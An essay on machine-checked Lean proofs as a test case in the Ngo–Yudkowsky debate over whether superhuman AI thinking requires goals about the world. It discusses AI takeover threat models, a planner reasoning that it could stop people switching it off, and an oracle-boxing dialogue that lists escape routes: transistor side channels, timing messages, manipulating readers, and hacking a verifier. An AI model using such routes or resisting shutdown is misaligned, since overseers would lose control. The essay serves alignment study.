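# Machine-checked mathematics as a test of whether superhuman thinking needs goals about the world

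## Machine-checked proof and the question it is used to test

Machine-checked mathematics is written in a language so strict that a computer can confirm every step of a proof. The software for writing and checking it is called a *proof assistant*. Examples include Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), but much recent AI work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2014. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called *formalisation*, and it can be slow. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, mentions two famous results that took a lot of expert labour to formalise, the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture (on the densest way to stack spheres).

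Mathematicians wanted proof checkers so they could be certain that proofs were correct, but AI researchers also use them to train AI systems. Checking a proof takes little computation and needs no human judge, so a system can attempt millions of proofs and learn from the ones that pass. A system trained this way might become better at mathematics than any living mathematician, and it is not obvious that it would have to learn anything about people, laboratories or money to do so.

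That possibility matters to an argument about the dangers of AI. In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, held a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They disagreed about whether an AI can think far better than humans without also being the kind of thing that pursues outcomes in the world. Theorem proving came up as a test case, and looking at a proof helps show why it is a good one.

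### A small proof in Lean

The sum of two even numbers is even. On paper the argument takes a line: if a is s + s and b is t + t, then a + b is (s + t) + (s + t). Here is the same argument in Lean, adapted from a tutorial by ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin:

```
theorem sum_of_two_evens (a b : ℤ)
    (evenA : Even a) (evenB : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  unfold Even at *
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := evenA
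  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := evenB
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem. The letters a and b stand for integers (ℤ), `evenA` labels the assumption that a is even, `evenB` does the same for b, and the claim comes after the last colon. Everything below `by` is the proof, and each line of it is a *tactic*, a single proof step that the user gives to Lean. After each tactic, Lean displays the *proof state*, which consists of the current assumptions and whatever remains to be proved. Lean's term for what remains is the "goal", which is unrelated to goals in the sense of things an agent wants.

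| Tactic | Assumptions about a and b afterwards | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| (before any tactic) | `evenA : Even a`, `evenB : Even b` | `Even (a + b)` |
| `unfold Even at *` | `evenA : ∃ r, a = r + r`, `evenB : ∃ r, b = r + r` | `∃ r, a + b = r + r` |
| `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := evenA` | in place of `evenA`, an integer s with `hs : a = s + s` | `∃ r, a + b = r + r` |
| `obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := evenB` | in place of `evenB`, an integer t with `ht : b = t + t` | `∃ r, a + b = r + r` |
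| `use s + t` | no change | `a + b = (s + t) + (s + t)` |
| `rw [hs, ht]` | no change | `(s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t)` |
| `ring` | no change | nothing |

The sign `∃ r` reads "there is an r such that". The opening tactic replaces the word `Even` by its definition in Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain: a number is even if it is some r added to itself. The two `obtain` lines give names to the numbers that the assumptions promise. Then comes `use s + t`, the only line with an idea in it, which proposes s + t as the number whose double is a + b. After that it is substitution and school algebra. (The tutorial's version spells out the laws of algebra in its last line, where `ring` here does the job in one word.)

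A tactic is a program, possibly a long one with bugs in it, but the proof's correctness does not depend on it. The official Lean textbook describes tactics as instructions for building a *proof term*, which is the full argument in Lean's core language. For the even-number theorem, the main part of that term is a pair consisting of the number s + t and a proof that a + b equals twice that number. The *kernel*, a small program inside the proof assistant, takes the finished term and accepts or rejects it. Its work is routine and, according to *What is the kernel?*, a technical description of Lean's checker, consists of operations such as substituting for variables, reducing expressions and testing whether two expressions are equivalent.

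Because of this division of labour, *Type Checking in Lean 4* can treat tactics as wholly untrusted code. However complicated they get, a user has to trust only the kernel. The same holds for AI, since a neural network's proof goes through the same kernel as a person's.

### Checking a proof and finding one

The kernel checks the proof above by working through one term from end to end, and no step requires guessing. Checking remains manageable at a much larger scale. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean, separate from the original, that can verify all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's own.

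Someone searching for a proof, however, can take a step that Lean accepts but that makes the proof impossible to finish, and it may take many more steps for this to become apparent. Where the proof has `use s + t`, its writer could have typed `use s`, `use 7`, or any other integer expression, and Lean would have accepted it. With `use s`, the remaining claim becomes a + b = s + s, which is false unless b is zero, and no later tactic can repair it. In another example from the textbook, a tactic called `generalize` can turn the true claim 2 + 3 = 5 into the claim that 2 + x = 5 for an arbitrary x, which nobody can prove.

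The number of possible attempts also grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If there are b tactics worth trying at each step and the proof is d steps long, there are b^d possible sequences. With fifty tactics per step, a six-step proof has 50^6 sequences, about 15.6 billion. A hundred-step proof has about 10^170, far too many for any computer to try, but checking one of them means going through only a hundred steps.

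In principle, a program could find proofs without any judgement. It could list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one, and it would eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. In practice, this would usually take too long, and for a statement without a proof the program would run forever. Jiang and colleagues describe the same limit in a classic automated method for first-order logic, a standard formal language of mathematics. The method finds a proof of any valid formula, but it may never stop searching if the formula is not valid.

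A prover therefore needs a good sense of where to look, which AI systems try to learn. Sometimes little is needed. In an example from ZIB, asking Lean to search its library for the even-number theorem returns a one-line proof, since Mathlib already contains a theorem about sums of even integers. An open problem has no such entry to look up.

### What the kernel's acceptance establishes

According to the Lean reference manual, when the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file and its imports declare. This guarantee is strong because it holds even if no human understands the proof or trusts its source.

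The guarantee a machine-checked proof gives has conditions. Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so a theorem can look finished while something it depends on still contains a `sorry`. A command that prints the axioms behind a theorem exposes this, and a complete proof should show only Lean's three standard axioms. A user can also declare an extra axiom, in which case the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

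The developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For high-stakes cases they recommend a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. The tool then builds the proposed proof in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the computer), replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the theorem stated in the trusted file. The user still has to trust the soundness of Lean's logic, the code of the kernel, comparator and the sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement.

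Better software can reduce most of these risks, but the risk that the formal statement does not express what its author intended is harder to remove. The kernel treats "even" only as a label for a definition. Mathlib's definition uses r + r, whereas the textbook for Lean defines its own `IsEven` as "a = 2 * b for some b", and a human reader can see that the two agree. If someone left out the 2 by mistake, a would count as even whenever a = b for some b, so every integer would be even. The kernel would still correctly accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers.

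This kind of difference between what a *verifier* checks and what people wanted is called a *specification gap*. A verifier here is any procedure for telling whether a proposed answer is right, such as a kernel or a laboratory experiment. Jiang and colleagues insist that acceptance also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or matters to anybody.

### Planning towards a proof and planning towards a state of the world

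*Consequentialist planning* means choosing actions because of their predicted outcomes. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky described the problems he had in mind more abstractly. A function R turns each possible input x into a result, a second function S scores that result, and the task is to search for an x for which S(R(x)) is high.

Theorem proving fits this description. The input x is a list of tactics, R(x) is the proof state they produce, and S is 1 if nothing remains to be proved and 0 otherwise. A prover that picks `use s + t` because it predicts the algebra will then work out is planning, in a small way. But an AI whose task is to get a factory built is also planning. Its x is a series of orders, payments and emails, R(x) is what suppliers, builders and the planning office do in response, and S measures how close the factory is to completion.

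The two cases differ in R. Lean computes the effect of a tactic exactly, so a prover can find out what a tactic does by running it. No one can run the suppliers in advance to see what they will do, so the factory planner needs a *world model*, an internal representation of the physical and social world that it uses to predict what happens there. With a good enough world model, it can also work out that the factory will not get built if someone switches the planner off or cuts its budget, and that it could act to prevent either. Much of the worry about goal-directed AI starts from that inference. If a planner's outcomes are all proof states, its calculations seem to have no place for a person who could switch it off.

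"Goals about the world" are goals like those in the factory example. Whether real theorem provers are as self-contained as this sketch suggests is a contested empirical question.

*Superhuman* also has a narrow meaning here. It means better than the best human experts at the stated task and implies nothing about other tasks. Chess programs, for example, have been superhuman at chess for decades without gaining any ability to run a business.

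### The dispute behind the test

Yudkowsky entered the debate believing that making a very powerful AI safe is extremely difficult. He described a future in which, for between three months and two years, only a few groups have an AI that could become dangerously superhuman. After that, too many groups have one, and one of them destroys the world. To prevent this, somebody has to use those months to carry out a *pivotal act*, which is an act large enough to stop others from building the AI that would destroy the world. He argued that unaided humans couldn't carry out such an act, since otherwise they could do it now, and he knew of none that they could.

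His stock example was to build molecular-scale self-replicating machines, release them into the open air and have them melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he did not plan to do this and had in mind a different act that would be easier to carry out safely. He used the example to show how much power the job takes. It relies on *molecular nanotechnology*, proposed machines that build things by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Nobody has built such machines, and building them has become this debate's standard example of transformative work that might need a superhuman engineer.

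Why would an AI that can design them be dangerous before anyone gives it a harmful order? Ngo distinguished solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world, and thought that AI might do much of the former with little of the machinery needed for the latter. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its makers call the task. He said the danger comes when a problem forces a powerful mind to think about subjects in which harmful strategies are easy to find.

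Yudkowsky also held that training an AI to do one task well makes it able to do others that have much in common with it. A system trained to drive red cars very well, for example, will also be able to drive blue ones. In the same way, he argued, whatever lets an AI make nanomachines work in the complicated conditions of the open air would also let it steer events and people. He limited this claim to the minds that current research methods are likely to produce, and said that his model of intelligence rules out very little.

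An AI that far surpassed humans at some deep intellectual task without having goals about the world would be evidence that superhuman thinking doesn't need such goals. Ngo suggested theorem proving as a possible example. He expected that an AI that learns only to prove theorems could go far past human level without caring about real-world outcomes. Yudkowsky doubted that the abilities involved are as separate as they look.

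People can take three positions on the example. The most hopeful is that theorem proving shows that a superhuman thinker without goals about the world is possible. A more guarded view is that such a prover may well be possible, but that this tells us little about the more useful tasks people want AI to do. The third is that mathematics is a poor guide to physical engineering, whatever turns out to be true of provers.

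## The view that a theorem prover can surpass humans without goals about the world

On 5 September 2021, in the first conversation of the series, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He gave the example of an AI trained to prove theorems, perhaps by pitting a setter, which proposes statements, against a solver, which tries to prove them. Ngo's intuition was that the solver could by default go "far beyond human level" and do so "without having goals about real-world outcomes".

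He left the details open. In a simple version, the setter writes a statement in Lean, the solver tries many times to prove it, and the kernel checks each attempt. A setter that earned points whenever the solver failed could win by proposing false statements, so its reward should be highest for theorems that the solver proves about half the time. If p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, a reward of p(1 − p) does this. It is 0 when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. As the solver improves, p rises towards 1 on the old theorems and the setter has to find harder ones. People don't need to write the problems, and human ability doesn't limit the solver, because it isn't copying human proofs.

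Ngo meant a mind that understands mathematics better than people do, and perhaps understands only mathematics, rather than a machine with a vast stock of memorised tricks. Such a mind would still plan its proofs, but Ngo distinguished an AI that works out the best plan for a hypothetical scenario from one that chooses what to say as a means to its own goals. He argued that an AI could do consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. The solver would be an example, because it would find a proof without using it to pursue a further goal.

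### Why Ngo expected no such goals

Training adjusts a neural network towards whatever raises its score, so it does not reinforce a trait that never raises the score. Ngo imagined an AI scientist that trains on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It becomes very good at finding patterns in the data, but if someone runs it for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing, because long-term memory is a specific skill that its training never required. He thought an AI might lack self-awareness for the same reason, and so could solve scientific problems with little idea that it is an AI or that anyone is training it. Practically every organism models itself, but Ngo fairly strongly expected that an AI would not come to do so by accident.

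Humans are good at mathematics and also seek power, but Ngo attributed the power-seeking mainly to their evolutionary history. People evolved in surroundings where they constantly had to keep themselves alive and where taking over the tribe benefited them. Genes also pass on very little of what parents know, which he called a genomic bottleneck, so each child has to learn about the world afresh. This made people more "agentic" (more inclined to pursue goals of their own) than they would otherwise have been. Training on theorems imposes none of these conditions. Ngo thought that humans without the emotions and reward signals evolution gave them would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He saw mathematics as closer to pattern recognition than to running a company, which takes motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods.

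Evolution also did very little to make brains good at science. Ngo inferred that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, since evolution prepared human brains far more for the second task.

Ngo's evidence from AI was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It could do a range of reasoning tasks while barely acting as an agent, and it lost coherence when it ran for long. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if developers had been unable to get reasoning out of language models without first training them to act in complex environments.

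Yudkowsky thought that Ngo saw these abilities as separate because he didn't know what theorem proving draws on. Ngo answered that not knowing how different human abilities work also tends to make people lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas behind them would assume that anything sentient must both see and hear. AI's history gives Ngo some support. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which he wrote later that month, starts from the observation that AIs far less general than people had expected solved several "grand challenges", including chess.

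Finally, Ngo thought that modelling the real world comes in degrees, from physics equations that hardly differ from mathematics problems to people moving around in bodies. Data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is sensory experience of a sort, but it is very different from what people see and hear as they control their bodies. So even if some scientific work needs a little knowledge of the world, it might not need the kind that helps anyone seize control of it.

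### The argument as premises

Put in order, the case runs like this:

1. A setter and a solver, with a proof checker as their only source of feedback, can produce a prover far better than any human.
2. Training gives a network the traits that raise its score, and seldom gives it complicated traits that don't.
3. Goals about the world, and the knowledge and self-awareness needed to pursue them, don't raise the solver's score.
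4. Deep mathematical ability does not bring such goals with it as a by-product.
5. Therefore a theorem prover can far surpass humans without having goals about the world.

The argument depends most on premise 4. If mathematics at this depth relies on the same mental machinery as steering events, training on theorems would build that machinery because it helps with theorems, even if nobody had rewarded the solver for steering anything. Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars attacks this premise.

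### Whether the sealed training loop is enough

Premise 1 is a forecast about ability, and it could fail if the setter keeps producing statements that are hard only because they are long, such as enormous calculations. The solver would then become superhuman at something no mathematician cares about. Developers could fix this by starting from a model trained on human mathematics, or on human writing in general. But the solver would then start with a good deal of information about people, and the claim that its training never touched the world would no longer hold. Ngo's argument therefore applies most clearly to a prover that learns from formal mathematics alone.

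The idea in premise 2 also appears in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a post that imagines someone running a powerful text-prediction model. The user reasons that the model has no drive to gather resources, because gathering them was never the best thing for it to do in training. The post's title suggests that the user may be mistaken to feel reassured by this, because strong optimisation could be dangerous even in a system that doesn't look like an agent.

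Yudkowsky's more specific objection to premise 2 was that a limit on an AI's attention window, the material it can take into account at once, can fail. Such a limit was already on his list of precautions, though he didn't think the list made anything safe. Ngo suggested that developers could get the limit automatically by training AIs on tasks where a long attention span brings no benefit. Yudkowsky replied that the AI still has a memory of earlier events if the material in front of it, or its internal state, carries traces of them. He also brought up Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained with an attention span of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked with one of about 4,000. Ngo said the tenfold increase didn't surprise him. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a hundredfold increase. Ngo said that would surprise him a little, but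 he assumed it would happen eventually.

If Ngo's imaginary scientist trains on experiments that last a day, a tenfold stretch gives it ten days, which is already longer than the week after which he pictured it losing track. A hundredfold stretch gives it more than three months. Transformer-XL is weak evidence for this, since using more text to predict the next word is much easier than sticking to a plan for longer. Still, a limit that rests only on the length of the training tasks seems unreliable.

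The exchange did not address a further problem specific to theorem provers. Proofs of hard theorems can run to thousands of lines, so the prover must keep track of what it has established and why, and its file of finished lemmas (intermediate theorems) works as a memory. A prover far beyond human level would therefore probably have the long-range coherence that Ngo hoped training would leave out. Any lack of goals about the world would then have to come from what the prover thinks about rather than from a short attention span.

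Training is more likely to leave out self-awareness than a longer attention span. A longer attention span extends something the solver already has, but knowing that it is a program on a computer that people can switch off is a new subject. Yudkowsky distinguished whether an AI needs to model itself to do science at all from whether developers might build something so close to modelling itself that training could hit on it by accident, "especially if that was even slightly useful". A solver might well gain from knowing which kinds of theorem it tends to fail on, but this modest self-knowledge includes nothing about developers or off switches.

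### Pac-Man and the limits of a domain

Training never rewards a prover for trying to get more computers, because training can only reinforce what the prover is able to do. The prover can only propose tactics, and no tactic can buy a computer. This answers an obvious challenge to Premise 3, which is that some facts about the world would help a prover enormously. With ten times as many computers, for example, it could search ten times as many proofs.

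In response to Yudkowsky's remark that every AI output affects the world, a reader commenting on the published transcript argued that a Pac-Man player also affects the world, yet the best possible way of playing Pac-Man is harmless. For this reader, the important question is when the subject of an AI's thinking shifts so far that the most effective strategies start to involve people.

Pac-Man is a useful example because it contains something like a survival drive. The player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. Avoiding the ghosts early on helps with almost any ending a player might prefer, since death rules out every other ending. A program that learns the game well will therefore protect its character in nearly every case. It won't protect the computer it runs on, which the game doesn't represent and no move can affect. Similarly, a prover might learn to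 keep several lines of attack open, or to prove a general lemma early because it will help later. These habits resemble a politician's accumulation of power, but they concern only proof states.

Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually call a trained program an "agent". *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* recommends "policy", the neutral technical term for a rule that maps situations to actions, because "agent" assumes that the program has goals, which people ought to be investigating. A Pac-Man policy's high score doesn't settle whether it has goals in any sense that reaches beyond the game.

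The comparison with Pac-Man shows that a system can score highly in a sealed domain and still be harmless. But playing Pac-Man does not require a deep mind, so the comparison leaves open whether a mind that understands mathematics better than any human would think only about mathematics.

### Whether deep mathematics brings goals with it

The human record is the best evidence against premise 4, but Ngo and Yudkowsky interpreted it differently. In a later conversation, they argued about why human goal pursuit works so far from the environment that shaped it. Ngo said that it carries over only because people can reflect on it or because the environments are strongly similar. Yudkowsky thought it carries over because simple underlying patterns generalise widely. His example was that evolution trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna, and they also went to the moon. That example counts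 against Ngo's explanation of human ambition, and Ngo had already agreed that people don't seek power *only* because it resembles what they evolved to do.

But the savanna and the moon belong to the same physical world, and human ancestors spent their lives acting in it. The human case shows that abilities for dealing with the world can extend to mathematics. Ngo's solver would have to generalize in the opposite direction, from mathematics to the world, and no human has started from mathematics. The reader who brought up Pac-Man made the related point that evolution could hardly have selected people for proving theorems, so any creature like us that proves them would have to use abilities that evolved for something else. The fact that people reuse their skills with handaxes and rivals is therefore only modest evidence that a theorem prover needs such skills.

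The same consideration weakens Ngo's argument from brains and science. If evolution did little to prepare brains for science, a machine probably has plenty of room to do better. But the natural explanation for why brains can do science at all is that it shares a lot with the things evolution did prepare them for.

GPT-3 is weak evidence for Ngo's claim that a mind could understand mathematics more deeply than humans without having goals about the world. It reasoned without acting much, but Yudkowsky attributed its success to huge numbers of shallow memorised patterns. The evidence is also dated, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. Chess programs are a stronger precedent because they far surpassed humans, although chess is a much narrower domain than mathematics.

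Yudkowsky replied to the idea that contact with the world comes in degrees by saying that the amount matters less than the facilities needed to produce any of it. Making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be hardly easier than making a million, because both require modern biology. Ngo accepted the point about facilities, but thought that an AI can have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about affecting the world, and that how much it has may depend on its training data. His argument about the solver requires less than this, because the solver's training data contain no effects on the world and so give it no practice in reasoning about them.

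Ngo also said that even if some level of intelligence does require the deep patterns of thought that lead an AI to pursue real-world goals, that level might be far above human intelligence. Premise 4 can then be weakened to the claim that mathematics brings no such goals until a prover is well past the best humans, which is enough for the conclusion. This seems to me the most defensible form of the premise, though neither man offered a way to measure where the level lies.

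### Drexler's bounded services

Two years before the debate, Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, had made a broader case for powerful AI without goals of its own in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He objected that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed looking instead at what AI systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises a service as something that delivers bounded results for a specific task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. A service can be superhuman at its task. People can still build agents within this framework, but EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* describes agency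 as an optional capability.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the report gives the example of a future Google Translate. It might translate between hundreds of languages and handle multilingual puns better than any native speaker, but it would still be a translation app and wouldn't want to take over the world, or even to become better at translating.

A theorem prover fits Drexler's definition. It takes a statement and a budget of computing time, and it either returns a proof or stops when the budget runs out. It is in one respect an easier case than the translator, which has to learn a great deal about people to translate their jokes well. If a superhuman translator could know all that without having ulterior aims toward them, a prover that knows only mathematics should be less worrying still. But the budget limits how long a service runs and doesn't show what happens inside it. Drexler's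 framework therefore gives developers a reason to build bounded provers, but it does not establish premise 4.

Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler. He called the ideas important but said he was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote a post whose title also begins *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thought his abstract model fitted the AI of the time quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

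## The view that a goal-free theorem prover may be possible but says little about more useful tasks

Yudkowsky did not deny that Ngo's theorem prover could exist, but he doubted that people could learn much from it about the work they most need from AI. He gave his reasons one at a time, in response to each point Ngo raised. In a preface to the transcript, he asked readers not to present any one of them as his main argument, because he would have made different points to someone with different doubts.

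### What Yudkowsky granted

In their first published conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a hypothetical in which aliens would give humanity a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It says, roughly, that c is seldom much bigger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. Yudkowsky said that this offer would create a plausible but uncertain way to save the world. Developers could try to build a "shallow mind" that learns a huge number of simple proof patterns by self-play and searches very deeply with them, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do.

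Memorised patterns help because they narrow the search. With fifty tactics worth trying at each step, a twenty-step proof has about 10^34 possible sequences. If patterns from earlier proofs cut the fifty tactics to three, about 3.5 billion sequences remain, and a computer can try them all. A proof of the ABC conjecture would be far longer than twenty steps, so the patterns would have to be very good, but this was consistent with Yudkowsky's model of intelligence.

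Yudkowsky added that a mathematician built along the lines of GPT-3 would still need an outer program to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that taught itself chess and Go. He thought this outer program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so a prover that is superhuman at formal mathematics but not agentic would plausibly be much easier to build. Later that month, in a comment on Ngo's written account of his view, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, before the world ends.

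These concessions stop short of Ngo's claim in two ways. Ngo had in mind an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do, but the ABC prover understands it less deeply than they do. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI that reached the level of a "village idiot" by training only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He said he wouldn't know how to build even a pure theorem prover, of the kind that could save the world, without killing everybody.

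How much the concessions cover depends on how far shallow patterns can go, and Yudkowsky had already revised his view of that. In a later exchange, he and Ngo discussed whether GPT-3's abilities supported the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's expectation that AI progress would be more continuous and predictable. Yudkowsky allowed that they were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

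### Subgoals, and cars of two colours

Ngo had described mathematics as closer to pattern recognition than to running a company. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is very much about goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to bigger ones. For instance, to show that there are infinitely many primes, a mathematician first shows that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. She chooses this lemma because she can see how it will help her prove the theorem, and she would look for another if it didn't help.

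Yudkowsky worried that an AI could learn this way of working in mathematics and then be able to use it elsewhere. He compared it to an AI that drives red cars and never has to drive a blue one, but could do so as soon as anything directed it to.

He allowed that developers can try to make an AI that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to, and that in principle they could design one that can't drive them. But he argued that they can't expect to get that inability just by leaving blue cars out of the training, because the first good red-car driver that training finds is likely to drive blue cars too. *AGI Ruin*, a later essay on MIRI's website, puts this more bluntly, stating that all algorithms for driving red cars generalise to blue ones. Its preface adds that nothing on its list of difficulties is impossible in principle.

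The comparison explains Yudkowsky's position more than it supports it, because everyone knows that paint doesn't affect steering, while he and Ngo disagreed about how proving theorems relates to manipulating people. As evidence, he cited the brain, which has a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", even though humans design cars. He also cited GPT-3, which generalised across subjects with a simpler architecture than he had expected. Years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had argued, against Yudkowsky, that AI would need separate training for many specific domains.

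GPT-3 is evidence against Hanson's view. But it learned from text on nearly every subject, so it shows that one network can learn many skills from varied data. It is not a test of a prover trained only on formal mathematics.

Ngo suggested measuring the danger of an AI that designs nanomachines by comparing how much extra reward it would get from starting to model humans with how much it would get from improving at its job. Yudkowsky replied that human abilities didn't arise in this way. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were better at chipping flint and outwitting each other, and the same genes later enabled people to build nuclear power plants. Ngo thought this happened only because each human generation has to learn its goals afresh, and they didn't discuss the point further. By Ngo's measure, a sealed prover is as safe as possible, because it gets no reward for modelling humans.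 If Yudkowsky is right, though, it could become better at modelling humans even when the measure is zero.

He thought the obvious successors to current methods were extremely liable to generalise to taking over the world once they became superhuman enough at some task X, but the level of skill at which this happened would depend on X. For theorem proving, that level would plausibly be higher, particularly if a shallow network only recognised patterns and a separate program did the searching. He considered profitable tasks, and every task he could think of that would save the world, much more problematic.

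Each task has a level of skill that is dangerous and a level that gives people what they need. A task is a good use of AI if the useful level comes first. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that the dangerous level is high for theorem proving, but he saw no reason to expect the same for scientific research.

### How science differs from proof

Ngo said he had started with theorem proving because it was the clearer case, but that he was mainly thinking of solving scientific problems, with alignment (getting an AI to do what people want) as a particularly hard example. Yudkowsky asked him to predict why science would be a harder case. Ngo guessed that it was because people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor and added that science involves inventing hypotheses about the real world and, on many interpretations,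 designing experiments.

Training a theorem prover doesn't reward persuasiveness, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing it seems. But when people score an AI's answers, an answer that convinces them is rewarded as much as a correct one, so training favours knowing what convinces people.

Hypotheses matter because forming them requires the AI to model the real world. Suppose a drug works in one laboratory and fails in another. The cause might be a chemical impurity, a technician who mislabelled the samples, or a manager who wanted a good result. An AI that is good at finding causes will consider all of these, so it will think about people. A statement in Lean has no hidden causes of this kind to find.

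To design an experiment, the AI must also predict the effects of its own actions. If it thinks two hypotheses are equally likely and both predict a positive result with probability 0.5, the test can't distinguish them. If one predicts a positive result with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the test yields about half a bit of information on average, where one bit would settle the question. An AI that searches for informative tests is searching for actions with particular effects on the world. Yudkowsky called this planning, and the function R in his search problem now depends on what laboratories and suppliers do.

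An AI could do some science without running experiments, for example by analysing data that others had collected at the Large Hadron Collider. Yudkowsky accepted that this would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", though such an AI might still turn into an active scientist internally if that was a simple way to solve its problems. He put alignment research at the most dangerous end of the range, beyond even the engineering of nanosystems. He thought alignment research would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

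Yudkowsky also weakened his own contrast a little by remarking that the way humans do mathematics involves inferring the causes of sensory experience, and that the two may be impossible to separate. If so, a deep enough prover would already have part of what makes a scientist dangerous, and mathematics would be less safe than his concessions imply.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversation, gave another reason for treating proofs and plans differently. His notes describe what he took to be Yudkowsky's view, that a plan good enough to steer history to a narrow target is frightening whatever produced it. To work in practice, such a plan must contain ways of getting back on course when something goes wrong, including when humans try to stop it. A finished proof contains no such mechanisms, because it is a fixed text that doesn't adapt to whoever runs it. A prover's output is therefore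 safer than a strategist's even if the two have similar minds, so people can learn little about strategists from a prover's harmless output.

### The provability oracle

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky uses a dialogue to explore how safe an AI can become if its makers keep adding restrictions, and what it could still do. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions (an "oracle"), and Bob looks for ways it could go wrong. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics.

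| Alice's proposal | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| An AI that only answers questions | Its goals may come out wrong, and it may want to do something else |
| Seal it in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers | It might send other signals through the currents in its own transistors |
| Run it inside three layers of simulation and hide its hardware from it | It can manipulate the people who read the answers |
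| Don't tell it about humans | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| Allow answers of only a few bits | The moment at which it answers can carry a message |
| Control the timing, and ask which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI | It may pick the answer that leads to a hostile future AI |
| Let it output only proofs in ZF of theorems chosen in advance. A verifier prints 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys the verifier | None: this "might actually work", but it is now useless |

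The last restriction works and the one before it doesn't, even though people receive as little as one bit in both cases. The AI can give either answer when Alice asks about two policies, but when it has to submit a proof, it cannot get a 1 for a statement that has no proof, so people don't need to trust its motives. It can still withhold proofs. If people submit ten provable theorems, it can choose among 1,024 (2^10) patterns of ones and zeros, but every 1 will be correct. A 0 shows only that no acceptable proof arrived. *Relevant limited AI*, which presents a similar oracle as part of an open problem, adds the condition that the AI must not be able to hack the verifier.

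Bob's claim that the oracle would be useless is harder to accept as stated. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the oracle could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob replies that researchers at MIRI rarely know exactly which theorem they want, and that when they do, proving it has never taken them more than about a week. He says the oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's own field only perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems.

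Bob therefore means that the prover would be useless for preventing a catastrophe. An invention that moved whole fields forward by decades would still be one of the great events in the history of mathematics. His estimate of a week or a month also assumes that researchers would keep asking the same questions. People often find the right statement by trying wrong ones, and with a fast prover they could submit a hundred versions of a vague idea, along with the negation of each, and learn which ones fail. That might save much more than a month, though someone would still have to come up with the idea.

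Alice finally suggests that the AI could propose theorems itself. It might show researchers the form of a "tiling agent", an agent that can build successors without its goals changing. Bob objects that this restores the rich output that the restrictions had removed, and that a framework for building AI is a very good place to hide a trap. The same trade-off affects ordinary provers to a lesser degree. Mathematicians usually want to keep a proof and learn from it, which makes the prover more useful than Alice's oracle but also means that it passes more information to people.

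### Posing alignment as theorems

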